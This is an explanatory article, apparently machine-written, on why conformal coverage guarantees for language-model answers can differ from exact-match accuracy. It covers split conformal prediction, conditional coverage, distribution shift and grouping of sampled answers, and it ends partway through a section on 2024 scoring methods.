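# Why conformal coverage guarantees for language-model outputs can diverge from exact-match accuracy

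## Three ways to score a language model's answer

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of candidate answers from a language model for each question. It guarantees that these sets will contain an acceptable answer for at least a chosen share of questions, often 90%. Exact match, an older and simpler way to grade language models, checks whether the text of a single answer equals the answer stored in a dataset. Coverage and exact-match accuracy can differ widely for the same model on the same questions, partly because coverage is based on a set of answers rather than one, and partly because the two measures can count different answers as correct.

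Suppose a dataset contains the question "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" and lists "9 November 1989" as the reference answer, the one its makers stored as correct. Someone asks a language model this question ten times. The model's output is partly random, so it gives "November 9, 1989" four times, "1989" three times, "1990" twice and "9 November 1989" once.

Exact match accepts only the last of these ten answers. The other four full dates name the right day but put the month first, so they don't match the reference string.

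Semantic match uses a model to determine whether an answer means the same as the reference. This can be an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together; an entailment model, which predicts whether one statement follows from another; or a second language model acting as judge, which grades the answer using the question and the reference. Any of these should accept all five full dates and reject "1990", though real ones make mistakes. How they should score "1989" depends on how their designers set them up.

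The third method is human judgement, in which a person reads the answer and decides whether it is correct. Most people would agree with a good semantic matcher on seven of the ten answers. For the three that give only the year, they would probably want to know why the question was asked before deciding.

| Sampled answer | Times given | Exact match | Semantic match, full date required | Semantic match, year is enough | Human reader |
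|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "November 9, 1989" | 4 | wrong | right | right | right |
| "1989" | 3 | wrong | wrong | right | depends on the purpose |
| "1990" | 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| "9 November 1989" | 1 | right | right | right | right |
| Accepted, out of ten | | 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 or 8 |

So the same ten answers are 10%, 50% or 80% correct, and nobody has made an arithmetical error.

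### How exact match works and where it came from

Exact match is slightly more forgiving than its name. The official scoring script for the SQuAD benchmark, available as Hugging Face's *compute score*, first normalises both strings. It converts them to lower case, deletes every punctuation mark, deletes the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces. It then tests whether the two results are identical. Where a dataset lists several reference answers, the script compares the prediction with each and keeps the best result. Writing $N$ for the normalisation and $R$ for the list of references, the score of an answer $a$ is

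$$\mathrm{EM}(a, R) = \max_{r \in R} \mathbf{1}\{N(a) = N(r)\},$$

which is 1 if any reference matches and 0 otherwise. The score for a whole dataset is the average over questions, and a question without a prediction scores 0.

For the Berlin Wall question, normalisation turns "November 9, 1989" into "november 9 1989" and the reference into "9 november 1989". It doesn't reorder words, so the answer gets 0, the same score as "1990".

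The same script computes a softer score called F1, which measures how many words the answer and the reference share, regardless of order. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). "November 9, 1989" scores 1. "1989" has full precision but a recall of one third, for an F1 of 0.5. F1 counts shared words and does not test meaning, so the false answer "8 November 1989" scores 0.67, higher than the true but incomplete "1989".

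The procedure makes more sense in its original setting. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and crowdworkers marked the answer to each by highlighting a stretch of text in the passage. Systems also answered by selecting text from the passage, so if the date appeared there as "19 October 1512", a system that found the right place would return it in that form. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose this format partly because such answers are easier to evaluate than free text. A language model that answers from memory has no passage to copy from, so it writes dates in whatever style its training made most likely. Date styles also differ between datasets.

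Exact match was strict even when everyone could see the passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two more answers for each question in the development and test sets, partly to make the evaluation more robust, and used the agreement between annotators to estimate human performance. People scored 86.8% on F1 but only 77.0% on exact match. Much of that difference must come from people who highlighted overlapping stretches of text with different boundaries. *Quasar* (2017), another early question-answering benchmark, reports that human testers lost marks for entering "0" where the reference was "zero".

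The usual remedy is to accept more reference answers. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) adopted the SQuAD metrics for some 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts. If an answer was a Wikipedia entity, any alias listed on Wikipedia also counted as correct. About 93% of the answers in a sample of 200 questions were Wikipedia titles, so this applies to most of the dataset. Numerical and free-form answers kept a single reference. *What's in a Name?* (2021) added aliases from Wikipedia and Freebase, a database of entities, to three datasets. The largest improvement was on TriviaQA, where most answers are entities, while SQuAD had the fewest answers with any equivalent to add.

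An alias list works for things that have names. It could correct the score in an example from *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), where a model says that Hope Solo played "soccer" and the reference says "association football". It would not help with that paper's other example, where the reference answer to "What is Azkaban a prison for?" is "magical criminals" and the model describes wizards and witches who have committed crimes, because no database lists the possible paraphrases of a description. A rule could convert every date to one format, but the standard script doesn't include one.

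### Why people still use it

These complaints are nearly as old as exact match itself, which is still in regular use. *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026), a paper on language models that use tools, measures accuracy primarily by exact match and, on two of its datasets, checks predictions against all accepted aliases.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes string checks and other code-based graders as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Model-based graders handle free text better, but they cost more, can return different grades on different runs, and need checking against human graders, who are slow and expensive. A disputed exact-match score takes seconds to settle because anyone with the predictions and the script gets the same number.

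Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe a deeper difficulty, the "Key Problem", in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for deciding whether two wordings express the same idea are the language models under evaluation. String matching avoids this circularity because it compares only the text, not its meaning. Human judgement avoids it too, but Biderman and colleagues note that it can also be flawed and biased, especially on complex matters such as factual correctness.

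*Quasar* also argues that comparisons between systems may still be meaningful when the scores are too low. If every system loses about ten points to wording, the ranking stays the same. This is reasonable only if the systems write in similar styles. On the Berlin Wall question, a model that always puts the day first would beat an equally knowledgeable model that always puts the month first. The argument is also of little use for a coverage guarantee, because a promise of 90% coverage concerns an absolute level, which a measure that only ranks systems correctly cannot confirm or refute.

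### The trouble with "1989"

Semantic match handles differences in word order, but it doesn't settle how to grade an answer that gives only the year. Four published sets of grading instructions point to four different grades for "1989" as an answer to the Berlin Wall question.

- *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) uses a judge prompt under which the answer is correct. The prompt rejects a broader place, category or entity as a substitute for the reference, but makes an exception for dates: a year, or even a decade, may count as equivalent to an exact date when the two are consistent. A century is too broad.
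- Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, grade answers to their SimpleQA benchmark as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer that does not fully give the reference but does not contradict it falls under "not attempted".
- *Cortex* (2026) also grades SimpleQA answers on a three-way scale, but its prompt puts incomplete answers under "incorrect".
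- Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, have a fourth grade, "partial answer", for an answer that is accurate and nearly complete but at the wrong level of detail. That seems the natural home for "1989". Yet one of the worked examples in the same prompt marks "1.5" as incorrect where the reference is version "1.5.0", so a judge model could defend either grade.

The choice of label changes the overall scores. If the ten Berlin Wall answers were answers to ten separate questions, five would be correct, three not attempted and two incorrect under the definitions of Wei and colleagues. The share correct would be 50%, and the share correct among attempted questions would be five out of seven, or 71%. The *Cortex* prompt labels the three bare years incorrect, which makes both shares 50%. The prompt in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* labels them correct, which makes both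 shares 80%.

The question causes this disagreement, because "when" does not specify how precise the answer should be. Wei and colleagues required their question writers to ask "what year" or "what date" instead. A bare "1989" fully answers "what year" but not "what date". Careful wording therefore prevents much of the disagreement before scoring begins, particularly over dates, which make up about a third of the answers in SimpleQA. The questions in older datasets are not always worded this carefully, and neither are those people type into chatbots.

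### One answer, or a set of them

Unlike the scoring methods described so far, conformal methods do not grade each answer on its own. Many of them assume only black-box access, meaning that the user can send text to a model and read its replies, as often as the budget allows, but cannot see the model's internal probabilities. Companies that sell online access to their models often offer little more than this.

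Repeated sampling partly compensates for the hidden information. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) asks each question several times (for example, ten), groups the answers that say the same thing and ranks the groups by frequency. The largest group is the top answer. For the Berlin Wall question, if the two date formats are treated as equivalent, the full date ranks first with five answers, followed by "1989" with three and "1990" with two.

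A prediction set is the set of candidates the method returns for one question, here the top groups in the ranking. The method uses a batch of questions with known answers to determine how far down the ranking the sets must reach. Coverage is the share of questions whose set contains at least one acceptable answer. An acceptance rule, a function that takes a question and an answer and returns yes or no, defines which answers are acceptable. Mouzouni gives the example of a mathematics problem whose answer is 42, where the rule should accept "42", "42.0" and "forty-two". Exact match against the single reference "42" would accept only the first. The SQuAD script deletes punctuation, so it would turn "42.0" into "420".

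Suppose the method returns the first two groups for the Berlin Wall question, the full date and "1989". The set contains an acceptable answer under either version of semantic match, so the question counts as covered. If an evaluator scores the same ten samples by exact match, taking the most frequent wording as the model's answer, that answer is "November 9, 1989" and the score is 0. The same outputs count as a success for coverage and a failure for accuracy, even though the model's answer is correct.

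Suppose a dataset has 100 questions, and the prediction sets for 90 of them contain an acceptable answer. For 20 of those 90, the top answer is not the acceptable one, which leaves 70 questions with an acceptable top answer. For 25 of those 70, the top answer is worded differently from the reference, so only 45 match it exactly. Coverage of 90% and exact-match accuracy of 45% are then both correct results for the same dataset.

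Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, lists the discrepancy between semantic and exact-match accuracy among the considerable obstacles to using conformal methods on free text. Even if exact match is too harsh, coverage may not be the truer figure. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that defining correctness by entailment or by an acceptance rule weakens the link between the guarantee and true correctness, because such criteria may admit incomplete or misleading answers. As a mild example, a rule that accepts the bare year would count a prediction set containing only "1989" and "1990" as covered, even though a person who needed the full date would still not have it.

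## How split conformal prediction guarantees coverage

The coverage guarantee rests on a counting argument that doesn't depend on how the language model works. If a new question comes from the same source as 99 labelled questions, it is unlikely to be harder for the model than nearly all of them. Split conformal prediction measures how hard each labelled question was for the model, then makes its prediction sets large enough to contain a correct answer for all but roughly the hardest tenth.

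### The algorithm

The user needs an error level $\alpha$, such as 0.1, and a calibration set of $n$ labelled questions that played no part in training the model or designing the scores. The user also needs a nonconformity score $s(x, a)$, a number for each candidate answer $a$ to a question $x$ that is larger when the answer fits the model's behaviour less well. The simplest example for sampled text is the candidate's place in the frequency ranking: 1 for the top answer, 2 for the runner-up and so on. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the procedure in this form:

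1. Fix the score function without looking at the calibration set.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer to each calibration question. Call these scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold $\hat q$.
4. For a new question, return every candidate whose score is no higher than $\hat q$.

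When a question has several acceptable answers, Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, use the lowest score among them as the question's score. A prediction set contains an acceptable answer exactly when this score is at or below the threshold. If the acceptance rule requires a full date and treats the two date formats as equivalent, the Berlin Wall question scores 1, because the full date is the top answer. Under exact match, with each wording as a separate candidate, the question scores 4, because "9 November 1989" is the least frequent of the four candidates.

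Split conformal prediction uses separate data for building the score and for calibration. Full conformal prediction, an older version, uses all the data for both purposes but has to retrain the model for every possible answer to the new question, which is infeasible with a large language model. When the model is already trained, splitting only requires setting aside some labelled questions for calibration.

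### The rank argument

The proof relies on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the $n$ calibration questions and the new one would not change their joint probability distribution. Questions are exchangeable if they are drawn independently from one source or at random from one fixed pool. Because the user fixed the score function in advance, the scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ and the new question's score $S_{n+1}$ are exchangeable too.

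Assume for now that no two scores are equal, and line up all $n+1$ of them from lowest to highest. Every ordering is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to occupy each of the $n+1$ places. Its chance of being among the lowest $k$ is $k/(n+1)$. When it is among the lowest $k$, at most $k-1$ calibration scores lie below it, so the $k$-th lowest calibration score must lie above it and the prediction set succeeds. When it is further up the line, at least $k$ calibration scores lie below it and the set fails. Therefore

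$$P(S_{n+1} \le \hat q) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th lowest of the 99 calibration scores. The new score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among the calibration scores. The prediction set contains the correct output in 90 of those positions, so coverage is exactly 90%.

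The $n+1$ in the formula matters most when the calibration set is small. With ten calibration questions and a 90% target, the formula gives $k = \lceil 11 \times 0.9 \rceil = 10$, so the threshold is the tenth lowest score. A new score is equally likely to fall in any of eleven positions relative to the calibration scores, and ten of these are below the threshold, so coverage is 10/11, or 90.9%. The ninth lowest score would cover nine of the ten calibration questions, but coverage for a new question would be only 9/11, or 81.8%.

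The coverage guarantee does not require a good model or a sensible score. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) considers scores that are pure random noise. The resulting sets are random selections from the possible answers, so they are useless, but they are large enough to reach the target coverage. A weak model can have the same coverage as a strong one, but its sets will be larger.

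### Ties, and coverage above the target

Coverage can't be much higher than the target either, provided that no scores are equal. Rounding up adds less than 1 to $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, so

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(S_{n+1} \le \hat q) \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

For 99 calibration questions and a 90% target, this puts coverage between 90% and 91%.

The lower limit on coverage holds even when scores are tied. If ties are broken at random, the new score is equally likely to take any position in the sorted order, and whenever it is among the lowest $k$ it is no higher than the threshold. The upper limit can fail because a new score outside the lowest $k$ may equal the threshold, and the algorithm accepts every candidate at the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues add a term to the upper limit for the probability that the new score equals at least one calibration score. When scores are positions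 in a ranking, this probability is close to 1, so the upper limit is uninformative.

Suppose the highest-ranked acceptable answer is in first place for 70% of questions, in second place for 28% and lower for the other 2%. Sets containing only the top answer cover 70% of questions and sets containing the top two cover 98%, so no fixed number of answers gives 90%. With 99 calibration questions, the 90th lowest score will almost always be 2, so a user who asked for 90% gets 98%.

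Randomisation can remove this excess. In the example, the method could always return the top answer and add the runner-up with a probability of 5/7, which gives a total coverage of 70% + (5/7 × 28%) = 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates note that people usually skip this step in practice, understandably, since it leaves out a plausible answer at random. Without it, measured coverage well above the target may only reflect coarse scores.

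### Too few calibration questions

If $\alpha$ is smaller than $1/(n+1)$, the formula gives $k = n+1$, but there are only $n$ scores. By convention the threshold is then infinite and the set contains every possible answer. The new question is harder than every calibration question with probability $1/(n+1)$, so even a threshold set at the highest calibration score misses the correct answer that often. With 99 calibration questions, the smallest error level possible with a finite threshold is 1%. A 90% coverage target needs at least 9 calibration questions, a 95% target needs 19 and a 99.9% target needs 999.

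The options in a multiple-choice test include the right answer, but when a model answers in free text, the only candidates are the answers sampled from it, and all of them may be wrong.

### What the 90% is an average of

The probability in the proof covers the random draw of both the calibration questions and the new question. If someone repeated the whole process many times, with fresh calibration questions and one new question each time, at least 90% of the prediction sets would contain an acceptable answer. But users usually calibrate once and apply the same threshold to thousands of questions.

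The long-run coverage of a single threshold depends on which questions are in its calibration set. If these are unusually easy, the threshold will remain too low. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how often this happens. The result requires questions drawn independently from the same distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

For continuous scores the calculation is short. Let $F(q)$ be the probability that a new question's score is at most $q$, which is also the coverage of a threshold at $q$. The values $F(S_1), \dots, F(S_n)$ are then independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Coverage after calibration is $F(\hat q)$, the $k$-th lowest of these $n$ uniform values, and the $k$-th lowest of $n$ uniform values follows a $\text{Beta}(k,\, n+1-k)$ distribution. For $n = 99$ and $k = 90$ this is $\text{Beta}(90, 10)$, with

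$$\text{mean} = \frac{90}{100} = 0.9, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{90 \times 10}{100^2 \times 101}} \approx 0.030.$$

With 99 calibration questions, long-run coverage is between 85% and 94% for about nine calibration sets in ten. It is below 90% for about 46% of all calibration sets and below 85% for 6%, so a user has only a slightly better than even chance of getting the 90% coverage that the method is known for.

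Halving the spread in coverage takes about four times as many calibration questions. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

A user who can't label more questions can choose a stricter threshold. If the threshold is the $k$-th lowest calibration score, coverage falls below 90% only if at least $k$ of the calibration scores land in the lowest 90% of the score distribution. The binomial distribution gives the probability of this. With 99 scores, using the 95th lowest instead of the 90th makes that probability about 2.5%, so the user can be about 97.5% confident that long-run coverage is at least 90%. The stricter threshold also makes the sets larger, because average coverage rises to 95%.

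Published coverage figures vary even more than this, because researchers measure them on a finite number of test questions. With 99 calibration questions and 100 test questions, the formula in Angelopoulos and Bates gives a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, so an experiment that reports 86% coverage against a 90% target may be sound. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend repeating the random split between calibration and test questions many times and checking that the average coverage is close to the target.

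### Coverage for one type of question

Even a perfectly calibrated threshold can fail badly on some questions. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the prediction sets always contain the correct answer for group A and never for group B, coverage is still 90%. For a language model, group B might be questions about obscure people, and someone who asked only those questions would never get a set containing the correct answer.

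Statisticians call the average over all questions marginal coverage, and the coverage for a particular question or type of question conditional coverage. With question types $g = 1, \dots, G$, the two are related by

$$\text{marginal coverage} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} P(\text{type } g) \times (\text{coverage for type } g).$$

The guarantee applies only to the overall error rate, not to the rate within each group. Vovk gives the example of a 5% overall error rate that combines 10% for men with 0% for women, and notes that both groups could object to calling it 5%.

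If the user can list the question types beforehand, the remedy is to run the algorithm separately on each, which is often called Mondrian conformal prediction. Each type gets its own threshold from its own calibration questions, and the rank argument applies within each type. This needs much more data, because dividing 99 calibration questions among ten types leaves about ten for each. With ten questions, the threshold is the highest score, and the standard deviation of coverage after calibration is 8.3 points. A type with eight or fewer questions has no finite threshold.

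With many types, at least one is also likely to have an unlucky calibration set. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes that if each of $K$ groups has a small probability $\delta$ of missing its target, the probability that at least one misses is approximately $K\delta$. For ten independent groups with a 5% chance each, the approximation gives 50% and the exact probability is 40%. The paper uses a Bonferroni-style correction, which sets a stricter standard for each group so that the probability of any group missing is at most $\delta$.

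### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every question

Ideally, the 90% coverage guarantee would hold for each individual question. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) credits Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, with proving that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data.

The proof is easiest to follow with a fixed list of possible answers. Suppose that a method guarantees 90% coverage for every question, whatever the distribution of questions and answers. Pick any question $x$ and any answer $y$, even an absurd one. Now consider a second distribution, identical to the original except that with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ the question is $x$ and its correct answer is $y$. The guarantee also applies to this distribution, so the method must include $y$ in its set for $x$ at least 90% of the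 time. But a calibration set of $n$ questions contains the added pair with a probability of at most $n\varepsilon$, so the method almost always receives the same kind of data under both distributions. Under the original distribution, it must therefore include $y$ with a probability of at least $0.9 - n\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, that probability must be at least 0.9.

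Since $y$ was arbitrary, every answer on the list must appear in the set for $x$ at least 90% of the time. With 1,000 possible answers, the set contains at least 900 of them on average. For numerical answers, Barber and colleagues state the equivalent result that the prediction interval has infinite expected length.

Strictly, the theorem applies to questions that each have zero probability, like points on a continuous scale, whereas any written question has some probability of coming up. The practical difficulty is the same, because a particular question will hardly ever occur in the calibration set, so there is usually no data for setting a threshold for that question alone.

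Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, coverage of $1-\alpha$ within every subgroup that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to keep the overall miss rate at or below $\alpha\delta$. Even if all the misses fall in one subgroup of size $\delta$, the miss rate inside it is then at most $\alpha$. With this method, 90% coverage in every subgroup of at least 10% requires 99% coverage overall. Barber and colleagues proved that for continuous features no method can do essentially better, as measured by the average length of its prediction intervals. With 99 calibration questions, a 99% target requires using the highest calibration score as the threshold.

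The difficulty comes from requiring coverage in every possible subgroup, including arbitrary collections of unrelated questions. Useful guarantees become possible again if the user specifies a limited family of subgroups. If the subgroups overlap, Barber and colleagues use the largest threshold among the sufficiently large subgroups that contain the new question. Other researchers have weakened the requirement or added assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions one method that assumes the scores follow a mixture of distributions.

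### A threshold that depends on the question

Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), by Ye and colleagues, replaces the single threshold with one that varies with features of the question, such as how hard it appears to be for the model. A separate verifier model scores each sampled answer, with lower scores for better answers. The threshold for question $x$ is $\Phi(x)^\top \beta$, a weighted sum of the features $\Phi(x)$. CFC chooses the weights $\beta$ by quantile regression, which for a 90% target fits the thresholds so that about 90% of the calibration scores are at or below them.

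Fitting the curve only to the calibration questions would treat them differently from the new question, which would break the symmetry that the rank argument relies on. CFC therefore includes the new question in the fit. Because that question's score is unknown, the procedure considers trial values for it. The threshold is the largest trial value that is at or below the curve fitted with that value included.

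In theory, this guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ under any reweighting of the questions by a non-negative weighted sum of the features. If each feature marks whether a question belongs to a particular group, the guarantee holds within every group. If the features are smooth functions of difficulty, the guarantee holds only for smooth reweightings, so coverage may still fall below $1-\alpha$ on a narrow band of hard questions.

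Ye and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA with the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, drawing up to 20 answers per question. They divided the questions into two groups, using the entropy of the model's answers (how widely they varied) and the verifier's scores. These are the results for a target of 70%:

| Method | Overall coverage | Coverage in the worse group | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
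| One threshold for all questions | 69.5% | 49.3% | 0.90 |
| Fitted threshold without the conformal correction | 69.5% | 68.7% | 0.97 |
| CFC, shortened sets | 68.4% | 62.8% | 0.88 |
| CFC, full sets with a safety margin | 70.0% | 69.2% | 0.99 |

Coverage with the single threshold was within half a point of its target overall, but the threshold failed on half of the questions in the worse group. The full version of CFC almost closed the gap, with slightly larger sets. Average set sizes are below 1 because the methods return an empty set for some questions. The shortened version keeps only the candidates sampled up to and including the one with the best verifier score, so it can discard an acceptable answer sampled later. Its coverage fell below the overall target at all four error levels tested on TriviaQA.

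Most of the improvement came from letting the threshold vary. Without the conformal correction, the fitted threshold has no guarantee, and its coverage in the worse group was half a point lower than that of the full version of CFC. The correction helped more in a simulation with a 90% target, where it raised coverage in the worst group from 84.3% to 88.7%.

The choice of features mattered more. When Ye and colleagues used only the entropy of the model's answers, the shortened version of CFC covered 45.1% of the worse group, less than the single threshold did. The table shows results for the best feature set they found, so the gain on a new dataset will probably be smaller.

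On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the target coverage was 95% and the problems were grouped into five bands of difficulty. Coverage in the worst band rose from 79.9% with one threshold to 88.5% with shortened CFC, still well below the target. A much simpler baseline, which kept only the highest-ranked candidate for each problem, reached 86.5% in the worst band and 96.4% overall. When the top answer is right this often, a sophisticated threshold can improve little.

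### When the mix of questions changes

Exchangeability fails if the new questions come from a different source than the calibration questions. A change in the proportions of question types is enough to break it, even if the model is no worse at any type than before.

Suppose that 80% of the calibration questions are easy and 20% are hard, and that a single threshold gives 95% coverage on easy questions and 70% on hard ones. Marginal coverage is $0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 90\%$. If users then ask equal numbers of both, coverage drops to 82.5%. If 80% of their questions are hard, it drops to 75%. A new question's score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, because users ask more hard questions, whose scores tend to be high.

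This is common with language models, because developers often calibrate on a public benchmark and then deploy the system to people whose questions nobody has labelled. The assumption can also fail when the questions stay the same. A company may update the model behind its online interface, so that the old calibration scores no longer describe the model in use. Or a developer may try several prompts or score functions on the calibration set and keep the one that performs best there, which makes the calibration scores look better than the scores on new questions will.

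Setting a separate threshold for each type of question maintains coverage when the proportions of the types change. If coverage is at least 90% for easy questions and at least 90% for hard ones, it is at least 90% for any mixture of the two. This works only while the questions within each type stay similar to those in the calibration set, and it cannot help with types missing from that set.

Another remedy is to reweight the calibration questions so that they resemble the new ones. In the example with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, each easy calibration question would get a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and each hard one $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$, and the threshold would be a weighted quantile of the scores. With real text, nobody knows the right weights. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes related work that bases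 them on the similarity between calibration questions and new ones. The user then has to trust that this similarity reflects what makes a question hard for the model, an assumption the original rank argument did not require.

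## Building prediction sets from sampled text

Split conformal prediction returns every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold, so the user must be able to score them all. A multiple-choice question has perhaps four candidates. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ different ten-token answers, which is too many for any computer to score.

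Different strings can also express the same answer. An image classifier's labels are mutually exclusive, so a common score for a label is 1 minus its predicted probability. With text, an answer's probability is split among its wordings. If a model assigns 30% to each of three ways to write the correct date and 10% to "1990", the correct date has a total probability of 90%, but each way of writing it scores 0.7 instead of the 0.1 that the date would score as a single label. A prediction set can also fill up with duplicate answers, because each wording counts as a separate candidate.

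Sampling replaces the endless list of possible answers with a short list of answers the model has given. Grouping those answers by meaning then removes duplicates.

### The common pipeline

Methods that work from samples alone mostly follow the same steps:

1. Sample $K$ answers to each question, with the same settings for calibration questions and new ones.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
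3. Give each group a nonconformity score based on its frequency, sometimes combined with other information.
4. Take the lowest score among the acceptable groups of each calibration question, and set the threshold from these scores in the usual way.
5. For a new question, return the groups that pass, usually with one wording to represent each.

The rank argument still applies, because every question goes through the same procedure. The $K$ answers to one question don't have to be independent. Mouzouni notes that dependence among them can worsen the ranking and so enlarge the sets, but it leaves the scores of different questions exchangeable. Taking ten samples for each calibration question but a varying number for each new one would break exchangeability.

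Mouzouni uses ten samples per question in the main experiments. If the acceptable group has a probability $p$ above one half, the chance that it fails to come first is at most

$$\exp\left(-2K\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right).$$

For $p = 0.7$, this bound falls to 1% at 58 samples. The bound is loose. For ten samples it gives 45%, while the exact probability is at most about 10%, even if all the wrong answers agree.

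Extra samples made little difference. They make the model's most probable answer easier to identify, but they don't change whether that answer is correct. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, the top answer on GSM8K was wrong for 6.4% of questions with one sample and for 4.6% with either ten or twenty. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, it was wrong for 21.2% of questions with one sample, 20.4% with ten and 20.0% with twenty.

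Drawing a fixed number of samples is simpler than trying to save money by stopping once the answers agree. Mouzouni derived a stopping rule that identifies the model's most probable answer with 95% confidence, but it needs at least 53 samples, even if all the answers are identical. Ten samples from GPT-4.1 for every calibration and test question in five benchmarks cost at most an estimated $84, but a prediction set for a new question requires ten more samples.

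### How grouping changes the rank

The effect of grouping is easiest to see with Mouzouni's score, which is the rank of the first acceptable group. If $c_{(1)}, c_{(2)}, \dots$ are the groups from most to least frequent and $A$ is the acceptance rule, the score of question $x$ is

$$s_{\text{rank}}(x) = \min\{r : A(x, c_{(r)}) = 1\}.$$

With exact match on raw strings, the Berlin Wall question scores 4, so a prediction set covers it only by including all four strings, one of which is false. If a short program first converts full dates to one format, the score drops to 1 and a single answer covers the question, even though the model's output is the same.

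A mismatch like this also affects other questions because they all share one threshold. If more than about a tenth of the calibration questions score 4 only because of their wording, a 90% target raises the threshold to at least 4. Every new question then gets up to four answers, including questions whose wording causes no mismatch.

Mouzouni ranked GPT-4.1's answers with and without grouping, at a 90% coverage target. On a film recommendation task from the BigBench collection, grouping cut the average set size from 1.81 answers to 1.10, or by 38.9% before rounding. On MMLU, it cut the average by 21.0%. Both tasks are multiple choice, where most of the variation is in how the model writes its chosen option. Grouping could shrink sets more on free text, but free text is also harder to group correctly.

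### When a correct answer loses the vote

In the running example, the most frequent string gives the right day. But a wrong answer can be the most frequent string when the correct answer is worded in several ways. Suppose a model answers "1990" 40% of the time, "November 9, 1989" 30% of the time and "9 November 1989" 30% of the time. Counting strings makes "1990" the top answer, and drawing more samples makes this result more certain.

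After the two date formats merge, the correct date has 60% of the probability. It is the most frequent answer about 73% of the time with ten samples and about 98% of the time with a hundred. Mouzouni shows that merging acceptable answers can never lower their combined probability and can raise it above that of the most probable wrong answer. When that happens, drawing more samples makes the correct answer more likely to rank first, whereas before merging it made that less likely.

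Grouping also raises the totals of wrong answers. If "1990" and "in the year 1990" were separate strings, they would merge. As the number of samples grows, the correct group is certain to lead only if its total probability exceeds that of every merged wrong answer. A total above one half guarantees this.

### Ways to group, and ways to get it wrong

When answers have a fixed form, ordinary code can group them by extracting a number, matching an option letter or running a program and recording the result. Grouping free text requires a model. Azizi uses embeddings and a greedy procedure. The first answer seeds a group, and every other answer joins it if its embedding is similar enough to the seed's. The first ungrouped answer then seeds the next group, and the process repeats until every answer has a group. Another method groups two answers when an entailment model classifies each as following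 from the other.

The result of the greedy procedure depends on the order of the answers. If "1989" comes first, its group may include both the full dates and "1990", even though a group started by a full date would have excluded "1990".

Mouzouni argues that such mistakes make the sets larger but leave the coverage guarantee intact. This is true when coverage is counted in groups, but the wording the user sees may still be wrong. If a faulty grouping step always put all ten answers together, every prediction set would consist of one group, which would contain the correct answer whenever the model had given it at least once. Measured coverage would be high and the sets would be as small as possible, but the wording shown to the user could be wrong most of the time. To rule this out, the acceptance rule has to check the wording that represents the group. Azizi uses the most frequent answer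 in each group as its representative.

Language models can also group answers. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, Mouzouni had GPT-4.1 label each answer as correct or incorrect. This creates at most two groups and pools unrelated wrong answers. If the correct answer appears four times and three different wrong answers appear twice each, the correct answer is the most frequent, but the "incorrect" group ranks first with six votes. For programming problems, Mouzouni reduced this pooling by grouping failed programs by type of error.

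### The 2024 scores: frequency with similarity

The first scores for models that return only text were more complicated than a rank. In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) started from the share of samples that gave each answer. They calculated that estimating a probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes 9,604 samples. Conformal prediction depends only on the order of the scores, so they used around 30 samples and took each answer's frequency as a guide to that order.

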